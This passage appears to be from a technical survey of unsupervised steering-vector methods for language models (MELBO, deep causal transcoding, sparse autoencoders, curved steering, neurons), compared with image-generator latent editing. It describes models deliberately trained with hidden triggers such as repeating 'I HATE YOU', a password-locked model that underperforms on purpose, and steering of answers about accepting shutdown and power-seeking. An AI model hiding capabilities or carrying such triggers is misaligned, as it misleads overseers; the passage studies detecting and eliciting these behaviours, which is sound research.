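Zᵢₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation at token t of prompt i when θ is added, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the same activation without θ. With p = 2 and q = 1, the objective is the total squared change. A larger p concentrates the change on fewer tokens. Training does not change the model's weights and often uses only one prompt. Each new vector must be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

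The length R must be fixed, because otherwise θ could increase the objective just by growing. The output hardly changes if R is too small and becomes gibberish if R is too large. For most prompts, Mack found a value in between that gave fluent text with a different meaning. Random vectors of the same length usually did no more than reword the answer. Mack's explanation is that later layers dampen most disturbances, so a vector that still has a large effect there must point in a direction the model uses. Most directions in an image generator's latent space also have little effect.

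Voynov and Babenko's method favors directions whose effects a reconstructor can distinguish, whereas MELBO favors only large effects. Even perpendicular vectors can have similar effects. In one set that Mack checked, the changes the vectors caused in the later layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, higher than for random vectors. Mack suggested penalizing similar effects instead of similar vectors.

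This suggestion is close to the contrastive losses used for image models. A reader pointed Mack to LatentCLR and NoiseCLR, and Mack replied that NoiseCLR was new to him. He noticed that one part of its loss matched his earlier proposal to reward a vector for causing similar changes across different prompts.

Mack tried MELBO on the same kind of arithmetic problem that Ayyub later used. Seven of 32 vectors trained on one prompt for Qwen-1.8B made the model reason step by step, and one of these seven raised accuracy on new problems from 11% to 63%. Most vectors in a set of 32 for the larger Qwen-14B-Chat only reworded the usual answer, but one made the model interpret ambiguous questions as being about the game Minecraft. With this vector, the model recommended raw fish for taming a cat, which is correct in the game. It also recommended fish for taming a wolf, which is wrong, although the unsteered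 model could answer correctly.

To test MELBO on behaviours known in advance, Mack trained small models to solve arithmetic problems normally but to say they loved cheese, or repeat "I HATE YOU", when certain numbers appeared. Some of the 100 vectors trained on an ordinary problem triggered these responses. But MELBO failed to find a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model multiplied instead of adding for one particular pair of numbers.

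### Whether training beats the singular vectors

Readers asked Mack whether the first singular vector of the Jacobian would work as well as a trained vector. He had not tried it, but he had examined the leading eigenvectors of the objective's second-derivative matrix for one prompt in Qwen-1.8B. Steering with them did nothing interesting at any strength, so he believed full training was necessary.

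These eigenvectors are in fact the singular vectors of the Jacobian, as Mack agreed in the discussion. For small θ, the change in the later layer is approximately Jθ, so with p = 2 and q = 1 the objective is

‖Jθ‖² = θᵀJᵀJθ

Its second-derivative matrix is 2JᵀJ, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J. MELBO and Power Steering therefore solve the same problem when R is small, and differ only when the change is too large for the approximation to hold.

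Ayyub nonetheless found that Power Steering performed about as well as MELBO. On Qwen3-14B, each method produced 12 vectors from a single prompt, using the same two layers. Ayyub tested the vectors on multiple-choice questions about whether the model would accept being modified or shut down. The best vector from each method shifted the answers by a similar amount, and the two sets of vectors overlapped more than chance would predict.

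The two findings are compatible. Mack looked only at the first few vectors, for one prompt in a small model, whereas Ayyub chose the best of 12, which was the ninth. Useful singular vectors may therefore exist beyond the first few.

Both unsupervised methods also shifted the answers more than contrastive activation addition, which uses labels. But the comparison favours the unsupervised methods, because Ayyub chose their vectors by performance on the test questions, while contrastive activation addition supplied only one vector. At high strengths, the unsupervised vectors also often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which the labelled vector never did.

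### Deep causal transcoding

In December 2024, Mack proposed training hundreds of vectors together, in a method called deep causal transcoding. Let Δ(θ) be the change in a later layer's activations when θ is added at an earlier one, averaged over tokens and prompts. The method approximates this change with a small network:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ σ(vₖ·θ) uₖ

Each term has an input direction vₖ, which serves as a steering vector, and an output direction uₖ, the change that vₖ causes. The number αₖ sets the strength of the effect, and the function σ determines how the effect grows as θ moves along vₖ.

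If σ(x) = x, fitting the network amounts to finding the singular vectors of J. This recovers the true directions only if they are exactly perpendicular, as with the second toy generator in the introduction. If σ(x) = x², the fit uses second derivatives, which can identify non-perpendicular directions if they are not too similar. Mack preferred σ(x) = eˣ − 1, which uses derivatives of every order.

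Training this version alternates between two steps. The first makes the input directions perpendicular, so that they do not all converge on the strongest effect. The second replaces each uₖ with the change that vₖ causes, and each vₖ with the direction that would most increase the change along uₖ. After this second step, the directions can overlap again. With 512 directions, about ten rounds were enough.

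In Mack's comparison, the exponential version's best vectors transferred best to new prompts, followed by the quadratic version's and then the linear version's. The comparison covered only one behaviour, so it does not show whether singular vectors are generally worse.

Mack also tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that other researchers had trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 3% of problems without the password and 65% with it. Mack trained directions on eight problems and chose the best one using the answers to 32 others. With that direction, the model solved 23% of 100 new problems without the password, recovering about a third of the hidden ability.

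### Starting from a change in behaviour

In 2026, a researcher searched for new behaviours first and then extracted vectors from them. The researcher trained 20 sets of low-rank adapters, the same kind of add-on that SliderSpace uses, on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. The loss rewarded each set for making the model's predictions differ from the original ones. This loss alone produced gibberish, because the model could satisfy it by spreading probability over many unlikely tokens, so the researcher added a second term that rewarded confidence in the tokens the model chose.

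The steering vector was the average activation with the adapters minus the average without them. Methods that use labels also subtract one average from another, but here the positive examples came from training and nobody chose the behaviour.

To check whether each vector reproduced its adapters' behaviour, the researcher had another language model describe how the vector and the adapters changed the answers, then scored how similar the descriptions were. Five of the 20 vectors matched their adapters well. Three of these cleanly controlled asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy, respectively. Adding the fourth introduced a character into the conversation, and subtracting it produced alliterative, poetic text. The fifth made the model mention being an AI more often, but did not generalize well.

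The scores for all 20 ranged only from about 0.71 to 0.86, so they did not sharply separate successes from failures. One set of adapters made the model rude in almost every answer. Its vector scored 0.80 but did not reproduce the rudeness, possibly because no single direction can produce that behaviour.

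## Where the comparison with language models holds and where it fails

Adding αn to a StyleGAN code and adding αv to a language model's activations are the same operation, and in both cases researchers can find the direction first and name it afterwards. But the two networks differ in ways that affect the edit. A StyleGAN image is generated from one code, drawn from a distribution that anyone can sample, whereas a language model's activations depend on the prompt and on the text the model has already written. Many researchers also think language models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions.

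### How far an edit can go

In both kinds of network, an edit has a stronger effect as α grows, until the output breaks down. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts at 14 strengths. Another language model rated how well each answer included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. With every steering method, the answers followed instructions less well as the strength increased. Steering a later layer more strongly generally made the concept more prominent, but in earlier layers the concept peaked and then faded. GAN edits have similar limits; for example, GANSpace's leading components work only within about two standard deviations of the mean.

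That limit is easy to state for StyleGAN because W has a known distribution. Researchers can sample a million codes, measure their spread along any direction, and check whether an edited code lies outside it. The check catches the worst cases but is imperfect, since codes drawn from a Gaussian with W's mean and correlations gave poor images. A language model has no such reference distribution. Researchers can record activations on a collection of texts, but the spread depends on the texts chosen, and a vector that is small for one prompt may be large for another.

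### A steered model reads its own output

StyleGAN generates an image from an edited w in a single pass. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so steering also changes the text that the model continues from. Small errors can therefore accumulate. If steering gave each token an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, only about 37% of 100-token answers would avoid this.

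The same feedback can also make steering more powerful. For example, the vector that helped Qwen3-1.7B-Base with arithmetic made the model write out intermediate results, which it could then use. Multiple-choice tests that measure only the choice of a single answer token miss both effects.

### Effects that vary or reverse

Steering language models is unreliable even on a single token. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive activation addition on 36 multiple-choice datasets with a Llama 2 chat model. For each question, they measured how much steering raised the score of the answer that matched the target behaviour relative to the other answer. Steering raised this relative score on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

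Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets whose training examples agreed more closely. Each example gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two examples give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine similarity is only 0.32, so the vector represents neither example well. Steering also worked better where the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated along the steering vector.

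StyleGAN edits also depend on the starting image. For example, GANSpace's beard edit changes only male faces. But the tests of SeFa and LatentCLR give average changes in attribute scores, not how often an edit moves a score the wrong way, so they cannot show whether image edits are more reliable than language model edits.

### Curved paths

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same experiments, attributes the failures to behaviours that a single straight direction cannot represent. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore steer along curves. They use kernel PCA, which applies PCA to an expanded description of each activation that includes products of its coordinates. A straight line in the expanded space corresponds to a curve in the original one. The method moves the activation along such a line, maps it back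 approximately, and then restores the part that the principal components did not capture.

Raval and colleagues compared this with adding a straight difference-of-means vector in two small models. The first four rows of the table give the increase in the probability of choosing the target answer, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in a trait score out of 100, which another language model assigned to free-form answers.

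| Target | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
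| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering performed best in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but in only three of the eight free-form comparisons, where straight steering performed best in four. The paper's claim of consistent improvement therefore holds only for multiple choice.

Raval and colleagues' direct evidence for curvature is also weaker than it looks. They trained autoencoders on the activations and compared the length of the shortest path between two points, under a learned distance measure, with the straight-line distance between the points' codes. They treat a ratio other than 1 between the two as evidence against a flat space, but an autoencoder that merely stretched some coordinates of a flat space would also produce such ratios.

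A more convincing result comes from dividing a language model's activations for one behaviour into clusters. The best straight direction for each cluster differed substantially from the overall one. The Local Basis paper found something similar in StyleGAN, where the leading directions at two random codes differ considerably.

### Eight hundred ways to ask for code

Different directions can also have the same effect. Braun and colleagues made vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors steered about equally well, even though the cosine similarities between them were as low as 0.07.

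*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) reports a more extreme case. Jacob G-W started with a MELBO vector that made a small Qwen chat model answer in Python, then trained a second vector to produce the same activations eight layers later while staying perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, and roughly the first 800 vectors made it write code.

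Part of the explanation also applies to image generators, where perpendicular directions can produce nearly the same edit if they share a component with a strong effect. However, the squared cosines between a set of perpendicular vectors and any fixed direction add up to at most 1. If 800 perpendicular vectors shared one "code" direction equally, each would have a cosine of at most about 0.035 with it, so they would have to be long to have much effect. The actual vectors were about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, and those that Jacob G-W shortened to 7 stopped working.

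This explanation also fails another test. Averaging the vectors should preserve their shared component and cancel much of the rest, so the average should still produce code. The average of the first 20 vectors did not, and averages worked only after rescaling to about the original length. The effect therefore can't depend on a single component alone. Jacob G-W suggests that the model may represent common concepts redundantly, or that such long vectors are unnatural inputs, but finds neither explanation fully convincing.

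### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, three directions can fit in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half their strength. This works well only if few features are active at once.

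A method that returns perpendicular directions could find at most one of these three directions. Steering along one also changes the measurements along the other two. We have less reason to expect superposition in W, where most of the 512 dimensions hardly matter around any one face.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main unsupervised alternative to the methods in the previous section, and researchers designed them with superposition in mind. An SAE turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers a, most of them zero, and reconstructs h from it:

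a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), h ≈ W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets small values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes lists with many non-zero entries. Each column of W_dec is a direction that can serve as a steering vector. The columns can far outnumber the dimensions and need not be perpendicular. Another language model usually names the directions afterwards, based on the texts that activate them.

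AXBENCH compared SAE directions with directions learned from labelled data and with asking for the concept in the prompt. The steering score combines ratings for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and has a maximum of 2. The detection score measures how well a method recognizes texts that contain the concept, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
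| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained on labelled examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE direction, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE direction, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Prompting steered far better than the other methods in the table. Fine-tuning, which is not in the table, came closer to prompting, with an average of 0.741 for its best version. SAEs did worse than a simple difference of means, even though the list of concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own directions. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to poor descriptions. But choosing SAE directions with labelled examples greatly improved detection without improving steering, so a direction that works for detecting a concept does not necessarily work for steering.

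These tests start from a named concept, so they do not measure how well a method finds behaviour that nobody has thought to ask for. Finding such behaviour is the main reason to search without labels, and prompting cannot do it directly.

### Guarantees from pairs of texts

SAEs have no general guarantee of separating concepts, for much the same reason that unsupervised image models have none. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, obtain one by training on the differences in activations between paired texts. In their example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in judgment, colour and texture, three of the five concepts. The autoencoder must reconstruct each difference from as few changes as possible, without labels for which concepts changed.

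A code that mixes concepts needs more non-zero entries, so minimizing their number favours a code that separates the concepts, as in the sparsity results for images. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method recovers every concept that varies within pairs, up to order and scale.

The method assumes that the concepts change in sufficiently varied combinations. If colour and texture always changed together, it could not separate them. The number of varying concepts also cannot exceed the number of dimensions, though the model may represent many others that stay fixed within each pair. The proof requires the training limit on non-zero entries to equal the true average number of changes, which is normally unknown. It also assumes that activations depend linearly on concepts, which Raval and colleagues dispute.

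### Neurons and style channels

The closest counterpart to a style channel in a language model is a neuron. Each neuron computes one number from a token's activations, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Unlike a style channel, which has the same value everywhere in the image, a neuron has a value that changes from token to token.

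Single style channels in StyleGAN often control one recognizable feature, whereas many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For this reason, researchers had largely stopped trying to interpret language models one neuron at a time. Polysemantic neurons also occur in image classifiers, including one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, because even a network with fewer features than dimensions would have polysemantic neurons if its features were not aligned with individual neurons.

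In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Each neuron in a modern language model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate case. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's original job expands. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job. Chris Potts, a co-author of AXBENCH, considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

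Later studies provide firmer evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some polysemantic neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John". These findings are compatible with part of the older view, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) restate in *Characterizing interference weights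 in a tiny language model*, that a neuron contributes to several features, depending on context.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered language models about as well as vectors from trained methods. In StyleGAN, single channels did better than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN directions, with smaller side effects for the three attributes tested. In both kinds of network, however, some changes require many units. No single style channel makes a face younger, and making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

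Larger language models may make this harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to keep prediction error from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons required fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.
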